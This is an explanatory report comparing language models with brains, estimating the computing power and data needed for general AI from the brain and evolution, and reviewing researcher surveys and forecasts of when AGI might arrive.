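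Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with recordings of people reading or listening to language. The best models predicted almost all the explainable variation in two of the three sets of recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the recordings better, but higher scores on other language tests did not reliably go with a better match. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as evidence that the brain's language areas are also suited to prediction.

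The word "explainable" matters because brain recordings are noisy. Suppose even a perfect model's predictions could reach a correlation of only 0.3 with the recordings. A language model that also reached 0.3 would score 100%, although it accounted for only 9% of the total variation.

High scores can also have simpler causes. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the recordings that Schrimpf's team had used. Some earlier tests had split the data at random, so a sentence in the test set could come from the same passage as sentences used to fit the formula. Brain activity changes slowly, so two recordings made close together may look alike whatever the person is reading. With the data split at random, the language models did worse than a trivial model that used only how close in time the recordings were.

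Feghhi and colleagues then kept neighbouring sentences together when they split the data. In one set of recordings, sentence length, sentence position and the meanings of individual words now explained most of what the trained language models had predicted. Context and sentence structure added a little. The match was therefore partly real, but much weaker evidence that brains and models process language in the same way.

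Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth also question whether next-word prediction explains why language models match brain activity. They found that a network trained to translate predicted brain activity well too. In their view, good language models find features that are useful for many tasks, and the brain may use those features without constantly predicting the next word.

Predicting responses to new sentences is a stricter test. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to find sentences that should produce unusually strong or weak responses in the brain's language areas. When new volunteers read these sentences, their responses were stronger or weaker, as predicted. This means the model had captured some of what drives those areas, even if it worked differently inside.

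In some respects, language models become less like people as they grow. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023) found that larger models are worse than smaller ones at predicting which words slow human readers down. One likely reason is that a very large model has seen so much text that it easily predicts rare names that would surprise most readers.

Vision networks can also reach human-like answers in a different way from people. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People usually said "cat", while the networks they tested often said "elephant". In a reply to the essay *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a vision researcher argues that even a network that predicts brain activity well needs to reproduce human results like these before anyone treats it as a model of human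 sight.

These comparisons show that training for a task can lead a network to represent some of the same information as a brain, but not that the network uses the information in the same way or learned it by the same rule. That is a problem for scientists who want to explain the brain, though developers who only want similar abilities may not need the methods to match.

### Language and thought

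A language model might also resemble only one part of the brain. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson (2024) reviewed evidence that the brain mostly handles language and thought separately. Some people with severe brain damage can hardly speak or understand sentences but can still do arithmetic, play chess and work out what other people believe. In healthy volunteers, the language areas respond strongly to sentences but very little to mathematics or logic problems. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is mainly a tool for communication.

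Most of the patients had learned language long before their injuries, so language could have helped them develop abilities they later used without it. The evidence that adults can think without language is therefore much stronger than the evidence that language contributes nothing to thought.

The close comparisons by Schrimpf and others were with the brain's language areas, so they don't show whether language models reason as people do. The brain's separation of language from reasoning also doesn't show that language models can't reason, because an artificial network could learn both from the same text and use the same parts for both.

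Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar separation inside language models. They adapted a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas, comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. In every model they tested, a small group of units responded more to sentences, and disabling it badly damaged the model's language. Only some models also had specialised groups for reasoning or for understanding other people. This suggests that training can produce separate language and reasoning systems but doesn't have to.

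### A workspace inside a language model

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in a language model. The idea of a workspace comes from the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed in the 1980s that the brain runs many specialised processes at once, mostly out of awareness. In his theory, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, and the other processes can then use it. This would explain how someone can see a word, say it aloud, remember it and base a decision on it.

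A structure like this could help a general intelligence combine its abilities on an unfamiliar problem. If training produced such a structure without anyone designing it, that would support the idea that some features of human thought are good solutions that different systems can find independently.

Part of the resemblance could still come from the transformer's design. For each token, a transformer has a shared list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to, so some sharing of information is built in. Limited capacity and selection of what enters would be better evidence that a workspace emerged during training, because the design doesn't build them in. Researchers can also test the supposed workspace by altering the information in it. If it is a workspace, several different abilities should change in matching ways.

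The theory is also disputed as an account of the brain. An experiment published in 2025, designed with supporters of the workspace theory and of a rival theory of consciousness, produced results that conflicted with important predictions of both. So even if a language model closely matched Baars's theory, that would not establish that it works like a brain or is conscious. The model could also have a workspace and still be unable to learn anything lasting from what passes through it.

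## What the brain and evolution imply about computing power and data

Evolution produced general intelligence without aiming at or understanding it, so at least one accidental route exists. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that this should give engineers great confidence that they can build it too. He pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before people managed it.

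*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two arguments that people draw from the evolution of human intelligence. The first is that if blind trial and error could produce intelligence, the problem can't be extremely hard, and clever engineers will probably solve it too. The second is that engineers could repeat the process by evolving programs on fast enough computers. Both arguments assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

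### Was evolution lucky?

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. In one, there is a smooth path from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence develops on most planets with life. In the other, workable designs are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life. In both cases, anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. So it isn't obvious that we can infer from our existence which possibility is real.

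Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. One of them learns that her room number is between 1 and 10. On one approach, the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were a random sample from the people who exist. A low number is certain if the coin landed heads but has only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. On the other approach, which adds the Self-Indication Assumption, her existence alone favours tails by 100 to 1. Her low number favours heads by the same ratio, so heads and tails are equally likely.

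On the first approach, our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve, because every evolved observer would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. On the second, our existence is strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because there would be far more observers like us if intelligence were common. Almost no evidence from biology could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a firm conclusion about the world from so little observation.

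The evolution of other intelligent animals helps address that worry. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows and elephants also became clever separately from our ancestors. Observers would find intelligence in their own ancestry however hard it was to evolve, but not necessarily in other lineages, so these cases are evidence that much of the path to intelligence was not difficult.

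However, all these animals inherited nervous systems that evolved only once, so luck may have been needed for that step. It may also have been needed to reach human-level intelligence, which none of them did. An octopus's brain might also work in a way that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program can't become a general intelligence by searching more positions.

The timing of evolution also gives a clue to how hard intelligence was to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that if life must get through several wildly improbable steps before its sun becomes too hot, then on the few planets where it succeeds, those steps tend to be spread fairly evenly over the time available. Nervous systems have existed for roughly an eighth of Earth's history, so a long series of such steps is unlikely to separate the first nervous systems from people, although one or two might.

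Some of the luck that evolution may have needed wouldn't matter to engineers, who don't need a stable planet or a new chemistry for powering cells. Evolution seems to be moderate evidence that a search can find general intelligence, but it can't show how long the search should take.

### What the genome can hold

Evolution did not store a finished brain in our genes, because the genome is much too small. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the two. To specify one connection, the genome would have to pick out the target from about 10^11 neurons, which takes around 37 bits. For 10^14 connections:

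10^14 × 37 bits ≈ 3.7 × 10^15 bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters. Each holds two bits, for a total of 6 × 10^9 bits. Even if every letter described wiring, the genome would be about 600,000 times too small to list the brain's connections. The genome of the worm *C. elegans* is large enough to list its connections, since a complete table of which of its 302 neurons connect takes only about 90,000 bits.

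Zador concludes that our genome contains rules for wiring a brain. Such rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. He also thinks these rules give animals much of their behaviour before they learn anything. A colt can walk within hours of birth. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrow, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs like its biological parents.

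If Zador is right, the training of an artificial network should be compared with evolution as well as with a child's learning, because the network starts from random numbers and its training also has to supply what evolution gave the child. Byrnes drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same small genome, which he took as a sign that most of the brain's abilities come from a simple learning algorithm. The genome's size is consistent with both views. The evidence on faces is also mixed. Zador cites monkeys that preferred faces the first time they saw any, but the monkeys that Arcaro's team raised without faces didn't develop the usual face patches.

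In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), Zador's group tested whether a tiny "genome" could produce a working network. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, the "genome", had only about 2,000 parameters and learned to generate those weights from labels for each pair of units. The network it generated recognised 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for the original.

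This shows that a small set of rules can hold a useful skill, at least a simple one. But the benefit was narrower than Shuvaev and colleagues had hoped. A network that started with the compressed digit skill learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started from scratch. With harder pictures, the compressed start gave the network a lead but didn't make it learn faster. In another test, the first layers did help with a new kind of picture. So innate knowledge of one task doesn't automatically produce a good general learner.

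### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain might have reached general intelligence through a new design or by becoming larger. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, found no sign of a new design in its cell counts. Our brain has as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. The cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but contains only 19% of its neurons, a similar share of neurons to that in other mammals. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) adds that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain is also as expected, and isn't the highest among primates.

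Brain size alone doesn't explain differences in intelligence across groups of mammals, because some pack their neurons more tightly than others. A capuchin monkey's brain weighs 52 grams and a capybara's 75, but the monkey is much more versatile. Elephants seem to be an exception even by number of neurons, because *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which leaves only about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, compared with around 16 billion in the human cortex alone.

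These findings support Gwern's comparison between brains and scaled-up networks. A human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and that increase accompanied language, science and the other abilities that set people apart. But counting neurons can't rule out changes in how they connect, and the number in the cortex is an imperfect guide to intelligence. One study estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many cortical neurons as we do. People with brains like ours also lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed or wrote, so much of what looks like the result of a larger brain may have come from knowledge that people built up together.

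### How much computing power is enough?

Researchers often compare brains with computers by counting FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition, and processing speed is measured in FLOP per second. In *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) asks what speed would be enough for a computer to do any mental task a brain can do, given the right software. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough for such a bridge, but a better builder might need fewer.

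Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. The one he trusts most adds up the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives a signal roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. If it takes between 1 and 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each one, the total is:

10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computing power. With 10^11 neurons and between 100 and a million FLOP per second for each, the range is again 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith guesses that learning and slower chemical signals wouldn't add much, though he is quite unsure about learning.

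Carlsmith's second method starts with image classification, which computers can already do. One network needs about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture, so at ten pictures a second, roughly the human rate, it uses 10^10 FLOP per second. If matching people fully would take 100 times as much, and this task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain would come to between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP per second. Carlsmith describes some of these inputs as "very made-up". Similar estimates based on the retina range from 10^12 to 10^20.

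The third method uses the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and a perfect computer with that much power could do at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary operations a second. This isn't a strict limit on the brain, which may not compute in the same way. The fourth method compares how quickly brains and supercomputers move information, and gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 operations a second, though Carlsmith hadn't checked those figures.

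Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. Nobody is sure how much a single neuron computes, and imitating every neuron with a network like the one Beniaguev's team trained could take about 10^21 FLOP per second. But a computer doesn't have to imitate every neuron to do what the brain does, so the lower figures seem more relevant to AGI than to brain emulation.

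A single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 low-precision operations a second. Its memory is much further from the brain's than its speed is. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take 100 terabytes, the memory of more than 1,000 such chips. Carlsmith's estimate is for running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation.

### One human lifetime

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy, used his work to estimate the cost of training. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asks about "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, there is no single obvious answer to how much computation "trained" the human brain, so she considered several. The simplest is the computation a brain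 does while growing up. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Google's PaLM passed that figure in 2022. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 lifetimes. How impressive this is depends on the speed one assumes for the brain:

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Computation in 32 years (FLOP) | GPT-4's training in lifetimes |
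|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 20 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 0.2 |
| 10^21 | 10^30 | 0.00002 |

If the brain's computing power is at the top of Carlsmith's main range, training GPT-4 took less computation than a brain performs in one lifetime. At his central estimate, it took much more, yet almost nobody thought GPT-4 was generally intelligent. The most natural explanation is that today's networks get less out of each operation than a brain does, or that a brain starts with an advantage.

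Cotra had expected something like this, so she multiplied the raw figure by about 1,000, which gave a median of 10^27 FLOP. Her reasons were that existing models already needed far more data than a person, that evolution may have built useful expectations into babies, and that human technology usually takes much more energy to manufacture than its natural counterpart. She admits the exact factor was somewhat arbitrary. She then raised the median to 10^28, because some rich company would probably have built transformative AI already if much less were enough. Outside estimates of the training compute for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, are around 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the largest training runs have only recently come close to her adjusted figures.

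Byrnes (2021), in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, objects to these adjustments. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that the brain uses a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning and that nobody yet knows how it works. We would then have no reason to expect the algorithm to need as much data or computation as today's networks. The fact that no company has built transformative AI with 10^24 FLOP would also prove very little, since companies can't use an algorithm that nobody has discovered.

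Byrnes also thinks the factor of 1,000 partly counts the same inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into operations on a chip. By Byrnes's rough figures, a computer doing 10^15 of these operations a second would draw about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts, even without the factor of 1,000.

He expects a good program to need even less computing power than Carlsmith's figure. A laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but it would take much longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. Similarly, simulating 30 neurons that produce a steady rhythm might take a lot of computation, while one line of code for a sine wave would produce the same rhythm.

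On these assumptions, computers have been powerful enough for years, and only the right algorithm is missing. Byrnes thought there was more than a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million, and a similar chance that large-scale systems would follow within ten years of the algorithm's discovery. He said he didn't exactly believe the assumptions himself. The argument makes the lifetime estimate very hard to test, because no failure with existing methods could count against it. It is a good reason not to treat 10^24 FLOP as a threshold that ordinary networks should have crossed, but it doesn't help predict when someone will find the missing algorithm.

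### Larger estimates

Cotra gave the lifetime estimate a weight of only 5%. She put more weight on a calculation for networks like today's. She assumed that a transformative model would run at about 10^16 FLOP per second, ten times her figure for the brain, and have around 3 × 10^14 parameters. In simplified form:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. The number of seconds per example depends on how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well. For predicting the next word this takes about a second, but for running a business it might take a year. This made an enormous difference to her results:

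| Basis of the estimate | Median training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| One lifetime, after her adjustments | 10^28 |
| Network with feedback in seconds or minutes | 10^31 |
| Network with feedback in hours | 3 × 10^34 |
| Network with feedback after about a year | 10^38 |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10^41 |

These figures all assume the methods of 2020, and better algorithms would lower them. The genome estimate assumes that researchers could find something as compact as our genes, with about 750 million parameters, and Cotra doubted that they could. The long-feedback estimates come closest to the problem of learning a job over months. If developers can break such jobs into shorter pieces that can be checked, the requirement could be far lower.

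The evolution estimate covers the computation in all the nervous systems that led to us. It assumes that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that each had a nervous system like a small worm's, doing several thousand operations a second. Over a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds, the total is roughly 10^41 FLOP, which is 5 × 10^15 times the computation used to train GPT-4. Even if the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year, which seems unlikely for long, it would take about 26 years to go from GPT-4's training run to one that large.

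Shulman and Bostrom had earlier made a rougher calculation that included animals outside our own ancestry. They put the number of neurons in the world's insects at about 10^24, and raised this to 10^25 to allow for all other animals. At 1,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, repeating a billion years of evolution in one year would take:

10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP per second

With more or less detailed model neurons, their range was 10^31 to 10^44. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10^16.

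Engineers wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution's work, though. Much of natural selection acted on traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and it often favoured animals that matured quickly over animals that learned well. Engineers could select for intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom say this might reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these figures.

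Evolution produced intelligence with the estimated amount of computation, so people sometimes treat that estimate as a maximum, but this is safe only if evolution wasn't lucky. If evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, engineers might have to repeat it many times. *Revisiting the evolution anchor* supports a figure of about this size by a different method, using the energy available to animals and their brains to calculate upper limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that animals also had a world to live in, and that simulating a rich enough world could take a great deal of extra computation. Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

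### Words or bytes?

A person also learns from much less text than a large language model does. Researchers on language learning commonly estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, so a teenager has heard perhaps 10^8. A large language model now trains on about 2 × 10^13 tokens, or about 1.5 × 10^13 words, which is 150,000 times as many. Reading that many words at four a second, without sleeping, would take about 120,000 years.

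LeCun argues that this comparison leaves out most of what a child takes in. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 5.8 × 10^7 seconds. The two optic nerves have about two million fibres, and he assumes that each carries one byte a second:

5.8 × 10^7 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

At three bytes per token, the model's text comes to 6 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has received twice as much data as the model. In an earlier calculation, from 2024, LeCun assumed about ten times as much data per fibre and got 10^15 bytes for the child.

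However, the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in about 7 billion bytes by LeCun's method, nearly all of them repetitive. Text carries much more information per byte because people write it to tell one another things. People who are blind from birth receive almost none of this visual data, yet they grow up as intelligent as anyone else. If that is because they learn a great deal through touch and hearing, as LeCun could argue, then intelligence doesn't depend on data from the optic nerve.

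Counting the information in people's behaviour reverses the result again. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2024 that behaviour, from typing to playing video games, reflects only about 10 bits of information a second. If a child learned from the world at that rate, it would have taken in about 70 million bytes by the age of four, and the model would have taken in roughly 800,000 times as much. That rate is probably too low, because people must absorb some things that don't show in their behaviour at the time. Nobody has a good way of measuring how much of a child's experience is both new and useful. LeCun is right that children don't learn from words alone, but his calculation doesn't show that they get more usable data than a language model.

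Evolution may make up some of the difference, as Zador suggests. The whole genome holds only about 750 million bytes, 80,000 times fewer than the model's text, but a small amount of the right information can save a learner a great deal of data. For example, the design that suits a convolutional network to photographs takes very little code.

### Training on what a child gets

Researchers can test how much of the gap comes from the method by giving machines a child-sized amount of data. In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, teams train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The data includes transcripts of speech to children. Much of the scoring uses pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and the model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

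In the first year, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words, so grammar, at least, evidently doesn't require that much text. Many teams tried presenting the simplest material first, as parents might, but this mostly didn't help.

The 2024 winner was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. The organisers found that models trained with more computation tended to score higher, even though the amount of text was fixed. Some teams had gone through the same text hundreds of times, which no child does, so from 2025 the organisers allowed at most ten passes. They also added a category in which a model could learn by interacting with another model.

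BabyLM models are still far from a teenager's abilities. They can judge grammar and answer some simple questions, but they can't be relied on to plan a trip or explain a joke. The results show that better methods can replace a great deal of data for one part of language, but not that they can do the same for reasoning. There has also been little support for LeCun's argument in the competition so far. In 2024, teams could train on pictures as well as text, but none of those that did outperformed the organisers' baseline models.

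Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues (2024) came closer to a real child's experience by training on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy named Sam wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The recordings covered about 1% of his waking life. One network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for what people said. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the words came from the same moment and less alike when they didn't.

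The researchers then gave the model a word, such as "ball", and four pictures to choose from. It picked the right one 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This was nearly as good as a commercial-scale model that had learned from 400 million pictures with captions. But the test covered only 22 categories of object, and the pictures came from Sam's own recordings. The model also had an advantage over Sam, because people had transcribed the speech and so had already separated it into words.

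Emin Orhan and Lake (2024) trained networks on 200 hours of one child's video, without words. On average, the best ones reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. BabyView, a later collection, has hundreds of hours of sharper video from more children. Models improved when trained on more of it, but they still did worse than models trained on carefully chosen pictures.

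So ordinary networks can learn the names of common objects, and a good deal about what things look like, from a small part of what one child sees and hears. They don't need built-in knowledge of objects for this, which weakens the strongest claims about innateness. But the model could only watch recordings of what Sam had chosen to look at. It couldn't drop the ball to see what happened, or point at something until somebody told it the name, as Sam could, and Sutton would consider this kind of interaction essential.

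## How researchers divide, and how their forecasts have fared

People who say that most researchers doubt scaling are usually citing one survey, from a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). Of those who answered, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI.

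### What the 76% rejected

AAAI sought opinions from its whole community, and 475 people responded. About two thirds worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and a fifth were students. They volunteered, so they aren't a random sample of AI researchers. Probably only a few had worked on the largest models.

News reports usually describe the result as 76% of 475 people, but fewer people probably answered the question. The survey covered many topics, and people chose which ones to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* reports that 36% answered those on hype. If the share who answered the questions on AGI was in the same range, the 76% would be between about 110 and 200 people.

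The wording of the survey question matters more than the number. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that researchers had rejected the scaling up of large language models, but the question covered every current approach and asked only about scaling. Both Hassabis and LeCun could therefore have answered "unlikely", although Hassabis thinks AGI probably needs one or two breakthroughs on top of large pretrained models and LeCun considers those models a dead end. The result shows that belief in scaling alone was unpopular, but not how many respondents thought scaling plus added methods would be enough. Reasoning models were also still new, so some respondents may have counted them as a current approach and others may not have.

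Many of them seem to have wanted more than a few additions. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, like the explicit rules that Marcus wants. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most respondents wanted a lot of this older kind of AI. But the 62% figure is hard to interpret because researchers disagree about what counts as symbolic. Marcus would count a language model that writes and runs programs as partly symbolic, and many of the people who build such models would not.

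A smaller survey from October 2026 separated these views better. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, says that the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. About 52% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said current methods were enough, and 26% said they might be.

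Many of the same researchers expected AGI soon. By Playtech's percentages, 68 of the 103 thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, while 54 thought it needed a breakthrough. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 people held both views. They presumably expect the breakthrough to come quickly, which is consistent with Alexander's argument about new approaches.

Researchers can also think that a method has brought AGI closer without thinking that it will achieve it. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), 57% of language-technology researchers agreed that recent work had advanced the field towards AGI in some significant way. The survey deliberately left AGI undefined.

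### When researchers expect AGI

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has been asking researchers when they expect AI to reach various milestones. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes the group's fourth survey. AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and analysed 1,580 responses. It collected the responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less of their work.

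The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests). LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

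Metaculus, a forecasting website, has two widely quoted questions. In the easier one, forecasters predict when a single system will pass a set of tests that includes a conversation test, a university entrance exam and an old video game. The harder one adds a robotics task, among other things. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that the harder definition is both too strict and too lax. A machine that could do most office work might fail the robotics task, and a machine that passed every test might still be unable to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

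| Forecasters | Date of forecast | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents | December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
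| Metaculus users | July 2026 | A system passes the easier tests | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | A system passes the harder tests | 2032 |

The condition on the LEAP dates is easy to overlook. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, and a 50% chance of 2050 or earlier if it did. Roughly, then:

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065.

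The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes far more capable than people soon afterwards. The group called 2027 the single most likely year, but its members' median dates were somewhat later.

### Definitions, wording and beliefs

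Differing definitions explain some of this spread. Metaculus users expect AI to pass the harder tests about four years after the easier ones.

The 56-year gap between the two AI Impacts dates is much stranger, because the questions describe nearly the same event. Portfolio notes that the survey's researchers don't know why the gap is so large. People may imagine a machine when they read about tasks, but an economy with employers, customers and laws when they read about occupations. Sarma and colleagues report that changing how the question is asked can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

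Some of the differences are the opposite of what the definitions would suggest. LEAP leaves out physical work, which should make its AGI easier to build than machines that do everything, yet its experts' date is 2050, eight years after the 2042 forecast. They also answered more than a year later, after a good deal of progress. One possible reason is that LEAP asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which might be long after it does. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another LEAP question for asking people to predict what other panellists will say, though one reader replied that researchers often use such questions to get more honest answers. The difference may also come from who answered. 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, and LEAP's economists may be less so.

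Beliefs about scaling account for much of the remaining disagreement, though none of these surveys measures how much. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) polled people at a 2024 workshop and suggested that those who expected AGI within a year or two thought only small improvements were left, while those who expected it to take more than two decades might doubt the whole approach. That was a guess about their reasons, and the Cybernews answers show that people who doubt current methods don't always expect AGI to come late.

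METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, can be used to turn such beliefs into dates. If it was 16 hours in May 2026, seven doublings would bring it to 2,048 hours, about a working year. The AI Futures Project's update of April 2026 put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. At four months, the horizon would reach a working year in September 2028. At seven months, which is closer to the average since 2019, it would do so in June 2030. Even a disagreement this large about speed moves the date by less than two years. Someone who forecasts 2050 must doubt either that the trend will continue or that success on METR's tidy software tasks would amount to AGI. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, reach very different conclusions.

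### Predictions that progress would stall

AI researchers in the 1980s had firmly decided that neural networks were a dead end, according to an MIT Technology Review profile of Geoffrey Hinton. In 2021, AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, suggested that the recent dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". Deep learning has since become more dominant, but the suggestion was cautiously worded, so it was more a poor guess than a failed prediction.

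Marcus wrote in a 2017 essay, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, that nobody had designed a machine that could read as reliably as an 11- or 12-year-old. This was fair at the time. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, in March 2022, he suggested that the field might already be approaching diminishing returns from scale. Within weeks Google announced PaLM, which did better than GPT-3 on a range of tests largely because it was bigger, and OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later. The 2022 essay was wrong about what larger models would do next. His complaint that these systems were unreliable was better founded, and they still have that problem.

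Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worked on the AAAI report, made a narrower claim. TechFinitive's *Today’s large language models may never be good enough* quotes him as saying in 2025 that the benefits of scaling "in the conventional sense" had plateaued about a year earlier. Progress as a whole plainly continued, but much of it came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so Russell could be partly right about pretraining. Outsiders can't easily check, because AI companies no longer publish enough about how they train their models.

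Numerical forecasts are easier to score. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43, so a single miss might be bad luck.

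But the forecasts that missed have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best model could do software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability, a stricter measure than METR's usual one. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was more than four fifths of the way from 1.5 hours to the year-end forecast.

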